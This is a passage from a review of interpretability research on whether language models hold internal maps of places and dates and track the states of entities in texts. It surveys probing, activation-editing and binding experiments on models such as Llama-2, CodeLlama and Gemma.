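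Those models had at most 345 million parameters, and Gurnee and Tegmark argued that this was probably why they showed so little geography. Barenholtz therefore tested static embeddings on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists. For most of the embeddings, the vector for a name was the average of the vectors for its words. This is crude because it combines "New" and "York" without any sign that they name a city. Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with.

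The table compares them with two language models on the same names. GloVe is another static word embedding, and Pythia-2.8B is a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
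| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For dates, the article vectors do about as well as Llama-2-7B, so the model's R² is not evidence of anything beyond associations between words. For places, Llama-2-7B is clearly better, with less than a third of the article vectors' median error. The article vectors also have an advantage because they already identify which place or person a name refers to, while a language model has to work that out, and because they were learned from Wikipedia, the source of the place names.

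R² can also hide differences in accuracy. Pythia and the article vectors have almost the same R² for places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong side of the world can outweigh many good ones.

Barenholtz also found that the names of places farther east had vectors more similar to those of British spellings such as "organising", while the names of places farther west had vectors more similar to those of "ucla" and "purdue", which refer to American universities. A probe can combine many such clues to predict a place's location, even though none of these words specifies it.

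### Positions within a country

A map should also show where places lie within a country. Barenholtz tested for this by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true positions and correlating the remainders. For latitude, the correlation was 0.36 for Llama-2-7B, 0.25 for the article vectors and 0.07 for GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that the language model's advantage is mostly in finding the right country.

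Another of Barenholtz's experiments suggests that this underestimates the model. A probe trained on places worldwide reduces its error most by getting the country right, so it may miss differences within countries. When Barenholtz removed all linear information about the country from Llama-2-7B's activations and trained a new probe on the rest, the within-country correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The activations therefore contain more detailed geography than the worldwide probe used. Removing what static word vectors also predicted lowered the new correlations only to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude.

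The scores for the United States support this. All those places are in one country, so knowing the country doesn't help, yet the probe on Llama-2-7B still reached an R² of 0.80. Knowing the state might explain much of that score, and Barenholtz did not test static embeddings on this list. For New York City, where knowing the state doesn't help either, the probe reached only 0.36 even on the largest model. The evidence fits a map that is accurate at the scale of countries and regions but vague at the scale of streets, at least in models of this generation.

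### How co-occurrence produces a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word counts contain maps at all. They assume that how often two dates or places occur near each other in text, beyond what their individual frequencies would predict, depends only on the distance between them:

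P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(d)

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities, d is the distance between them in time or space, and C is a function of that distance. For example, January occurs near February more often than near July. Karkada and colleagues found that the formula fits months and years in real text well.

Static embeddings learn the main patterns in the table of these co-occurrences. If the table depends only on distance around a circle, as it does for months, those patterns are waves. Let x be a month's position in the year, running from −1 to 1. Up to a constant factor, its vector is

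(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

For the co-occurrence function that best fits months, the strengths a₁, a₂ and so on decrease, so slow waves dominate. The first two numbers place the months on a circle, with January opposite July. Years and places don't wrap around, which changes the exact form of the waves, but slow ones still dominate. A linear probe can add up the waves to approximate x, just as a sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, so it can recover dates and coordinates from vectors that curve.

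Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. When the researchers deleted all co-occurrences between months from the table, the resulting month vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words vary with the seasons, such as "ski", which occurs more often with December than with August, and enough of these words can restore the order of the months.

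The theory applies to word embeddings, which can't adjust to context as language models do. In language models, the months formed a clearer circle in later layers when a sentence showed that "May" meant the month.

The theory makes the contrast between "mere statistics" and "a map" less sharp than it seems, because if co-occurrence depends on distance, compressing the statistics produces something with the structure of a map. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) makes a similar point about cognitive maps, arguing that a geographical map doesn't strictly require any spatial computation. Barenholtz's results still show that a successful probe is poor evidence for anything more than word associations, but a model might still be able to use a map that came from word associations as a map.

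Barenholtz's hardest test removed a whole continent from the probe's training data. Every representation then did worse than always guessing the average of the missing coordinates, with an R² for Llama-2-7B of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. On the wave account, a linear probe could fail this test even if the model had a complete map, because a sum of waves fitted to one part of a range can be badly wrong outside it. The failure does show that the probe's training supplies part of the layout.

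### Comparing distances without a probe

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing distances directly. For example, if a model's vectors for two colours are close together, the colours should also look similar. Gurnee and Tegmark cite two studies from 2021 as earlier evidence that language models reflect the structure of things they have never perceived. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick studied colour and spatial concepts. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the arrangement of colour words in a model with CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception.

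Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, applied this method to countries. For each country, they ranked the others by real distance and by distance between vectors in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and measured how well the rankings agreed. The average score was about 0.2, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, and they did not consider the result robust. Geography is thus only one of many things that make two countries' vectors similar, and a probe has to separate geography from the others.

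### Editing places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark warned that their probes did not show that the models use the decoded positions and dates. They looked for evidence of use by searching for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found "space neurons" and "time neurons" whose activations varied with location or date across different kinds of names.

They then fixed the value of one time neuron in Llama-2-7B while the model completed sentences saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19…". Different values could change the predicted decade in all three cases. They also set individual neurons to zero and looked for the predictions that worsened most. For one space neuron, these were mainly climate codes and temperatures, often for tropical places. For another, they included the word "Europe" after a description of Mount Elbrus as the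 highest mountain there.

These neurons affect predictions about places and dates. But the lists show only the ten worst-affected predictions for each neuron, and a neuron can help predict a climate code without being part of a map. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that the representations belong to a more comprehensive causal world model, but said they had not shown this.

Chen and colleagues edited positions more directly. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from the last layer of GPT-Neo. When they changed the activations at an earlier layer so that a probe would read more accurate coordinates, the classifier's accuracy rose. Edits in the opposite direction lowered it, and random noise had no effect. When they moved Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not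 by enough to change the answer.

The later layers evidently pass on some of the edited information. But Chen and colleagues added the classifier themselves, so this test does not show what the model itself would output. They therefore also tested the model's next word after a city's name and "is located in the country of". Edits towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while edits away from them lowered it by about 50 points, to almost zero.

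Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had little room to improve. The large drop could also come from general damage to the model, since the next-word test did not include equally large edits in unrelated directions. An edit that made the model place Tokyo in Argentina would have been much stronger evidence.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give clearer evidence that a model uses its internal representations of places. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When they replaced an internal state that represented Texas with one for another place, the model named a different capital. The edit changed the answer to match the new place, rather than only making the model less accurate.

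### Using a fact and using a map

A model can name the capital of Texas using only a link between Texas and Austin, without representing where either of them is. The same is true of Chen and colleagues' tests, because a link between Tokyo and Japan is enough to name the country. Both kinds of experiment can show that a model uses a fact about a place, but not that it uses an internal map of where places are.

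Someone with a map can work out which of two towns is farther north, or which city lies between them, without having learned each answer separately. Moving one town on the map would change all these answers together. Researchers could test whether a language model uses such a map by editing its activations for a town so that a probe reads a position 500 kilometres farther north but still in the same country. If the model relies on that position, its answers about the town's nearest cities, their directions and perhaps its climate should all change to fit, while its answers about the country and its language should stay the same. If the model relies on separate facts, the edit should have little effect or change a few answers in ways that don't fit together.

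Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Chen and colleagues tried such an edit. Researchers can run a related test without editing by taking a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan and checking whether all the routes it generates fit on one street map.

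## Tracking where things are in a text

A model can learn where cities are during training because their locations stay the same. In a new story, the situation can change from one sentence to the next, and the model can get this information only from the story itself. Researchers use the term "entity tracking" for keeping track of the people and objects in a text as events change them.

A model could track where things are by updating a record of the whole scene after every sentence, or by searching the text for the relevant events only when asked a question. Both methods can give the same answers, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

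### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked inside BART and T5, two models that encode a whole text before generating a continuation, for a record of the scene the text describes. They used two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid, then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts are transcripts of simple text adventures in which a player opens containers and picks things up.

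They trained linear probes to read the final state of every beaker or object from the encoder's activations. The table shows the percentage of entities whose state came out entirely right:

| Method | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5, with further training on such texts | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on T5, without further training | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 74.5 |
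| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guessing each entity's most frequent final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

Most of what the probes read evidently came from T5's original training on ordinary text. But the baselines are high because many entities never change. In Alchemy, the probe closed only about a third of the gap between assuming that nothing changed and perfect accuracy. In TextWorld, it closed 83% of the gap between the best guess and perfect accuracy. It read the complete state of the scene correctly in 14.3% of Alchemy texts and 53.8% of TextWorld texts. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) write in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster later showed that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

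The editing experiment is stronger evidence. In Alchemy, Li and colleagues read a beaker's final state from the vectors at its first description, near the start of the text, which is possible because the encoder lets each token take in later ones. They wrote two texts with the same starting contents. In the first text, the first beaker is drained at the end, and in the second text, the second beaker is. They then copied the vectors for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. If these vectors represent the beaker's final state, the model should now treat both beakers as empty, a situation that neither text describes.

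Li and colleagues checked whether the next instruction the model generated made sense with both beakers empty. For example, it should not pour from either of them. The share that made sense rose from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART. The models therefore use the information about the beakers in these vectors. As Li and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't show whether errors in that information cause the models' mistakes.

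### The box task

In 2023, Kim and Schuster introduced a test that makes it easier to separate tracking from copying. A text first lists the contents of seven numbered boxes. Later sentences describe new objects being put into boxes, and objects being removed or moved between boxes. The model then has to complete a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, give an example in which the first three boxes change as follows:

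| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | (empty) | peach, watch, apple | clock |

A model that copies the starting description will answer "peach" for Box 1 and miss the watch and the apple. A model that lists every object mentioned near "Box 2" will wrongly include the jar. Associations between words don't help either, because nothing about the number 2 suggests a clock.

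Drożdż and Heilbron report that in Kim and Schuster's early tests, models trained purely on text failed entirely, even with 175 billion parameters. The first model to succeed was GPT-3.5, which was specialised for code. In a follow-up paper, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal found robust tracking in a 13-billion-parameter model after training on 500 billion additional tokens of code, and in a 7-billion-parameter model after training on 2 trillion.

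Code may help because a program also changes the values of named variables step by step. But a list of instructions about numbered boxes resembles a program, so the improvement could come from familiarity with this kind of text, as Drożdż and Heilbron suggest.

### Linking names to facts

Before it can update anything, a model has to keep track of which object is in which box. This is called binding. If a text says that Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, the model has to connect Alice with Paris and Bob with Bangkok. It can't have learned these connections in training, so they have to be in its activations.

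Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models label the two members of each pair with a matching mark, which they call a binding ID:

1. The model assigns one mark to the first pair and another to the second. The marks don't depend on which names or countries the text contains.
2. It adds the first mark to its vectors for "Alice" and "France", and the second to its vectors for "Bob" and "Thailand".
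3. When a question mentions Bob, it finds the country whose mark matches Bob's and uses that country to answer.

If the model simply adds the marks, its vectors for person e and country a in pair k are

person vector = f(e) + b(k)

country vector = g(a) + c(k)

Here f and g represent the person and the country, and b and c represent the mark. Averaging over many texts with different names leaves the difference between the marks, c(2) − c(1). Feng and Steinhardt added this difference to the vector for the first country and subtracted it from the vector for the second. This should swap the marks, so that the model answers "Bangkok" when asked about Alice.

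The test used a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. Without edits, the model chose the right answer at least 99% of the time. Swapping the countries' marks cut its accuracy to at most 3%, and swapping the people's marks instead cut it to at most 1%. Swapping both brought accuracy back to at least 97%, because the pairs matched again. Edits with random vectors left accuracy at 97% or higher. The recovery after the double swap is especially good evidence, since two edits that merely damaged the model should do more damage together than either does alone.

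Feng and Steinhardt found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two model families. They also found that a model used a different binding mechanism for one question-answering task.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that order is what matters in these marks. They used texts that place seven objects in seven lettered boxes, starting with coffee, a stone and a map. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one direction in the activations for a box corresponded to the box's place in the list. When they moved the activations for the first box one step along this direction, the model answered that the box contained the stone. When they moved them two steps, it answered "map".

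The steps did not always move exactly one place along the list. In the same example, steps one to six gave the stone, the map, the map again, the string, the watch and the meat, skipping the coat, which was fourth in the list. Each place in the list covers a range along the direction, so an edit of fixed size can stay within one range or skip one entirely.

### Looking back for the answer

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses such marks between reading a very short story and answering a question about it. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

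They call the mechanism a look-back. The model makes two copies of a mark. One copy, the address, stays in the story next to the information that the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the place where the model produces its answer. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses in the story and retrieves the information beside the matching one. In the example, this takes two look-backs:

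1. The model marks Bob and the bottle as first, and Carla and the cup as second.
2. It copies Carla's and the cup's marks to the word "coffee" and stores them there with a mark for the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the last token. The first look-back matches them with those at "coffee" and retrieves the mark for the second drink.
4. The second look-back uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee" itself.

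To test this, Prakash and colleagues replaced the last token's activations with those from another story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The original answer is "coffee" and the other story's is "tea". When they replaced the activations after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activations contained the word. When they replaced them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer".

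Neither story would lead to that answer, but the mechanism predicts it. The activations copied at these layers specify that the model should retrieve the first drink, and the first drink in the original story is beer. The experiment shows that the model first identifies a position in the story and only later retrieves what is there.

The model could correctly answer the questions about all 80 stories in each experiment, so the mechanism explains only its successes. The stories also test less about beliefs than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest ones, neither character knows what the other does, and the model only needs to match each drink to the person who poured it. Prakash and colleagues also studied stories that specify whether one character can see the other, and found another look-back that retrieves information about the character being watched.

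Binding also appears in much simpler networks. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens whose pairings kept changing. Li and Webb then swapped the marks and counted how often the answer switched to the other attribute. It switched only 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens, but nearly always with larger vocabularies.

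A network without attention also reached 100%. Varied training data therefore seems to matter more than the transformer's design, at least for five-token sequences in which nothing changes. When the same words keep appearing in the same roles, a network can rely on the words themselves and has less need for a general way to pair them.

### Probing for the whole scene

These mechanisms connect facts that stay the same. Tang and colleagues studied what happens when sentences change the scene, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on code. They used the box task and trained three sets of linear probes on the activations at the last token before the answer:

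- Whole-scene probes had to identify which of the seven boxes each object was in, or that it was in none of them.
- Queried-box probes had to determine whether each object was in the box that the question asked about.
- Mention probes had to determine whether the text had mentioned each object at all.

If the model keeps a record of all the boxes, the whole-scene probes should work. On objects that the text had mentioned, their accuracy stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The queried-box probes reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The whole-scene probes therefore achieved at most a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing, and the queried-box probes about four fifths. The mention probes also did well, so the activations contained information about which objects the text had mentioned, but this information wasn't organised by box.

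Tang and colleagues also tried decoding from the other words in the final phrase and from the full stop after the last operation, in case the record was elsewhere in the activations, but the last token worked best. They could not decode the updated contents of a box from the sentence that had just changed it.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information from the whole text at once, when the text shows which box the question is about. The probe results did not support another possibility, that the model works through the relevant operations one at a time, from layer to layer, after the question appears. If it did, the box's contents after the first operation should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but the probes showed no such order.

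A failed linear probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, as the first linear probes on Othello-GPT showed. CodeLlama could store the scene in a form that these probes can't detect. The case that the model gathers information on demand therefore also depends on how it carries out the individual operations.

When an object is put into a box, the model tracks it much like it does the look-backs in Prakash and colleagues' stories. Some attention heads connect the new object with the box. Others pass on the object's place in the text, and the last group uses that place to retrieve the object's name. The model uses partly different heads for objects in the starting description, but it passes on their order along the same directions.

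### Removing an object everywhere

Removals are harder to handle by looking back at earlier text, because the model has to leave out an object that is still mentioned there. Tang and colleagues compared the scores CodeLlama gave each object with and without a sentence removing one of them. The removed object fell relative to the others, as it should. But it also fell when the sentence removed it from a box other than the one in the question.

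To find the cause, they trained probes to classify each combination of object and box as absent, present or removed. The probes could read this information both at the object's name and at the box number in the sentence. Erasing it only at the object's name often made the model list the removed object again, while erasing it only at the box number had no effect. In the earlier example, the model would therefore tag the jar as removed without using the information about which box it came from.

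In Kim and Schuster's texts, this shortcut always works. Each object occurs in only one box, so an object that leaves its box has left the scene. Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail when this was no longer true, and tested three situations with 300 texts each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, in per cent:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
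|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. The text removes the hat from Box 0 and asks about Box 3. | 84 | 49 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. The text removes the pill from Box 0 and asks about Box 3. | 56 | 27 |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it into Box 0 and asks about Box 0. | 62 | 1 |

The pill example is the clearest. Removing one pill shouldn't affect the other, but CodeLlama left out the second pill more than half the time. The hat example is harder to interpret because the instruction makes no sense, and a person might also conclude that the hat is gone.

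Erasing the tag restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama's failures with the hat and 73% of those with the pill, but only 24% of those with the peach. In the peach texts, the model also has to identify which operation came second, and erasing the tag doesn't provide that information.

The study predicted errors from the model's internal states before anyone had looked for them, which is better evidence than an explanation fitted to known errors. A model that updated a record of each box would not make these errors systematically. The results for the larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, are more mixed. It almost never failed with the peach, so it must have some way of combining a removal with a later return, but it still failed with the second pill in about a quarter of cases.

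### Swapping the contents of two boxes

In the box task, almost every operation names the object it affects. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tests a swap, which names only the boxes. In one example, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to say what is in R.

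A model with an updated record would connect R with the sock as soon as it had processed the swap. Oh and Demberg propose that the models leave the original connections in place and apply the swap only when they retrieve the answer. If the three pairs have the marks 1, 2 and 3, the swap is a rule for changing marks:

ρ(1) = 2, ρ(2) = 1, ρ(3) = 3

A question about R starts from mark 1. The rule changes it to mark 2, and the model retrieves the sock, the object with that mark.

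To distinguish the two accounts, they copied activations from a different text at either the full stop after the swap or the colon where the answer begins. If the model had already updated the scene at the full stop, copying there should change the answers for all three boxes. Copying there had only a limited effect, and that effect was on the box in the question. Copying at the colon had a stronger effect on the answers for all the boxes. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' account, although the models and the operation differ.

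They also found that 38 of the 672 attention heads in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time. Random sets of 38 heads were right 34% of the time, about the same as guessing among three objects. Llama models used the marks somewhat differently. Most of the experiments used a single swap, so they don't show whether the models can apply several in a row.

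### Networks trained on rearrangements

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to predict the final position of each object after a long series of rearrangements. An instruction to swap the first and third objects does not name them, so its effect on any particular object depends on all the earlier instructions. A model therefore can't find an object's position by looking for the last sentence that mentions it.

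They found that the models learned one of two methods. The first, called an associative scan, combines neighbouring rearrangements before knowing what the objects are. Eight rearrangements can be combined in pairs to make four, then two, then one. This takes three rounds, whereas applying them one after another takes eight steps. Saving steps matters because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

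The second method starts with a simpler calculation. Every rearrangement amounts to either an even or an odd number of swaps of two objects. The model first works out whether the whole series is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible final arrangements. With three objects, three of the six remain. The model then uses a scan to choose among them.

Transformers can therefore learn to combine changes in an orderly way. This doesn't contradict Tang and colleagues' result, because these models were trained specifically for a task in which a simple search would fail. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models don't combine changes this way because the box task names the objects that each operation affects. Oh and Demberg's swap is an intermediate case. It doesn't name the objects, but a model can handle a single swap by changing one mark. Texts with many swaps that don't name the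 objects would better test whether general language models have learned anything like a scan.

### Stories about tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron thought that the box task underestimated language models because it was too artificial. They wrote short stories in which, for example, Lila puts a bookmark into a bag and then moves it to a drawer. The hardest stories involved four objects and four locations. Models and people had to say where one of the objects ended up.

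In the explicit test, the model or person named the location. In the implicit test, people chose between two answers. For models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, one where the character later picks up the object from the right place and one where she picks it up from the wrong place. Guessing on the implicit test would be right half the time.

People answered 75.3% of the explicit questions and 79.3% of the implicit ones correctly. In the implicit test, accuracy among Pythia models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, reaching human level at 410 million. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect in both tests. Replacing the objects with invented words changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so associations between objects and locations can't explain the results.

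The claim that small models match people applies only to the implicit test. The Pythia models did no better than chance when they had to name the location. This could be because they had not been trained to answer questions, which is why the implicit test is useful. People also had at most 40 seconds to read each story, and the averages leave out participants who scored below 50%.

The stories are also easier to answer by searching than the box task is. In all the examples that Drożdż and Heilbron give, one simple rule produces the right answer: find the last container that the object went into. A model can apply this rule without knowing where any other object is. To list the contents of a box, it has to find every object that entered the box and leave out those that have since gone. The tests therefore differ in several ways at once:

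| Study | Changes in the text | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Objects enter, leave or change boxes, mostly by name | What is in this box? | The model lists the contents |
| Oh and Demberg | Two boxes exchange their contents | What is in this box? | The right object scores highest among the candidates |
| *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* | A series of rearrangements | Where is each object at the end? | A model trained for the task predicts the positions |
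| Drożdż and Heilbron | A character moves named objects around a room | Where is this object? | The model names the place, or prefers the right continuation |

The same model can therefore score highly on the stories and still make strange errors on the box task. It could locate a key correctly by searching for the last sentence about it, yet lose track of a pill because another pill had left a different box. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that their tests can't show which method the models use.

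### Whether a search can count as a model of the scene

A bank could store only a customer's deposits and withdrawals and calculate the balance when asked. That balance would be as correct as one updated every day. Similarly, a language model could have a complete description of a scene stored as a starting situation and a list of changes, as long as it combined them reliably.

This is harder to accept under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, which excludes states that are just as easy to read from the model's output. A probe can first read the contents of the queried box just before the model names them, so it may be detecting little more than the coming answer. The marks that connect boxes with objects are better candidates for a world model, because the model sets them up before any question and uses them later. But they represent the connections stated in the text,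 and Oh and Demberg's results suggest that the models don't update them after a swap.

People may not keep a full record either. Drożdż and Heilbron cite psychological evidence that readers often settle for a rough understanding of a text. In their explicit test, human accuracy fell from 87.2% for one object in one place to 65.0% for three objects moving between three places. A definition of understanding that required an up-to-date record of everything in the scene could exclude much human reading.

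Coherence is a more useful standard because it applies to both methods. Here it means treating texts alike if they lead to the same scene. One text might say from the start that the peach is in Box 0, and another might say that it was removed from Box 1 and then put into Box 0. The final scene is the same, but CodeLlama leaves the peach out of its answer to the second text 62% of the time. In these cases its method fails as a model of the scene because it combines the changes wrongly, and it would fail in the same way if it made the same mistake after every sentence. Llama-3.1-70B passes this test almost every time but fails the one with two pills more often, so it is coherent for some kinds of change and not for others.

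A model's design may also affect which method it uses. BART and T5 encode the whole text before they continue it, so they can store a beaker's latest state at its first description. In CodeLlama and the Llama models, each token's vector can depend only on the text up to that point, so the vectors at the first mention of a box can't include a later change. The model has to store the update further along in the text or work it out when it answers. Li, Nye and Andreas' successful edits are therefore evidence of an updated record in BART and T5, and don't contradict the evidence for searching in CodeLlama and the Llama models.

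## Structures learned from a prompt and left unused

The texts about boxes and beakers describe their scenes directly. Researchers can also build a structure into a prompt without describing it, then check whether a model represents the structure and whether it can use it. Some models represent it but fail simple tasks that depend on it, which is the clearest evidence that a state can be decodable even when a model doesn't use it.

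### Words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid. They took a random walk over the grid, moving to a horizontal or vertical neighbour at each step, and prompted the language model Llama-3.1-8B with only the list of words along the way. The model had to predict a neighbour of the latest word, and the words' ordinary meanings didn't help.

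After several hundred steps, the model gave most of its probability to valid neighbours, and its activations had also changed. Park and colleagues averaged each word's recent activations in a late layer and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The 16 points formed a slightly distorted grid. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the points formed a ring.

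To measure the match, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means neighbours have similar activations. Shrinking all the activations would also lower E, so later studies divide E by the same sum over all pairs of words. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

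### A ring of four words

An invented example with four words shows what it would mean for a model not to use such a structure:

```
   lamp --- fork
    |         |
   shoe --- cloud
```

A walk might begin "lamp fork cloud fork lamp shoe cloud shoe". Suppose that the model's vectors for the four words start at a squared distance of 2 from each other. After a long walk, neighbours on the ring are at a squared distance of 1, and opposite words are still at 2. The vectors now form a square, so a probe can recover the whole ring. The energy, which is the sum of squared distances between neighbours, has fallen from 8/12 of the total over all pairs to 4/8.

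The prompt then gives "lamp → cloud" as an example of a rule and asks which word goes with "fork". The rule is to move two places around the ring, so the answer is "shoe". Copying a word that came right after "fork" in the walk would give "lamp" or "cloud", which are both wrong.

If the model uses the ring, it should answer "shoe", and it should do worse when researchers erase the ring from its activations. If the model doesn't use the ring, the probe can still recover it as a perfect square, but the model has to answer in some other way, and erasing the ring doesn't affect its performance.

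A correct answer alone wouldn't show that the model used the ring. "Shoe" is also the only word that doesn't appear in the example or the question, so a model could find it by elimination. The real experiments have a milder form of the same weakness.

### Tasks that need the layout

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation inert for a given prompt if it plays no causal role in the model's response, even if a probe can decode it. They tested three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model, all open and with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They arranged words in grids or lines of 16 or 25, and the models' activations generally came to match these layouts.

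The first test changed only where the walk appeared in a conversation. In one version, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models reliably named a valid neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second. Their activations matched the layout about equally well in both, so a worse representation can't explain the difference.

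The second test resembled the ring example. After the walk, the model saw six or ten pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two cells down, and had to apply the rule to a new word. The best scores were about 40%, on the 4×4 grid. On this grid, naming a random neighbour would score 33% for a one-cell rule. For the two-cell rule, the six pairs and the question use 13 of the 16 words, so guessing among the other three would also score 33%. Even the best open models therefore did little better than they could have without using the layout.

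Lepori and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they couldn't learn the rule from the pairs. When given the coordinates of every word, the models typically scored much higher, and some exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. The researchers also found that activations for the same words matched the layout much less well in the example pairs, where the task required it, than in the walk.

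They then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, closed models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given an explicit description of the layout, both Gemini models reached ceiling accuracy. Hints about the grid's size and the kind of rule improved scores, but not to perfect.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that representations learned from a prompt are "largely inert", and that even the best models they tested can't reliably use patterns that first appear in a prompt. They would not count an inert representation as a world model.

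The evidence that a learned structure goes unused is weaker for the closed models, because the researchers could not examine their activations. The ceiling scores show that the Gemini models can apply the rule once they know the layout, but not that they had worked out the layout from the walk. When Lepori and colleagues asked the models to describe the structure behind a walk, the models sometimes failed to mention a grid of the right size. Some of the models' errors may therefore occur because they never represented the layout.

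### Demonstrations from other worlds

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that adding demonstrations to the prompt can improve the results. They placed up to 32 demonstrations before the question, each with a complete walk, the pairs that illustrate the rule, and a correct answer. They arranged the words differently in every demonstration, so the model couldn't copy the answer from one of them.

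The demonstrations raised accuracy on the two-cell rule in nine models. Six were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, and three were closed: GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32 demonstrations, although it was told to answer without explanation. In the Qwen3 models, demonstrations that used a different type of grid from the question also helped.

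The improvement didn't come from a clearer representation. In a middle layer of the smallest Qwen3 model, a probe for which words are neighbours scored 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16 of them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the demonstrations changed the directions in which the model stored the layout, perhaps to ones that later layers can use more easily. They also strengthened the match between the layout and the activations for words in the example pairs, which Lepori and colleagues had found to be weak.

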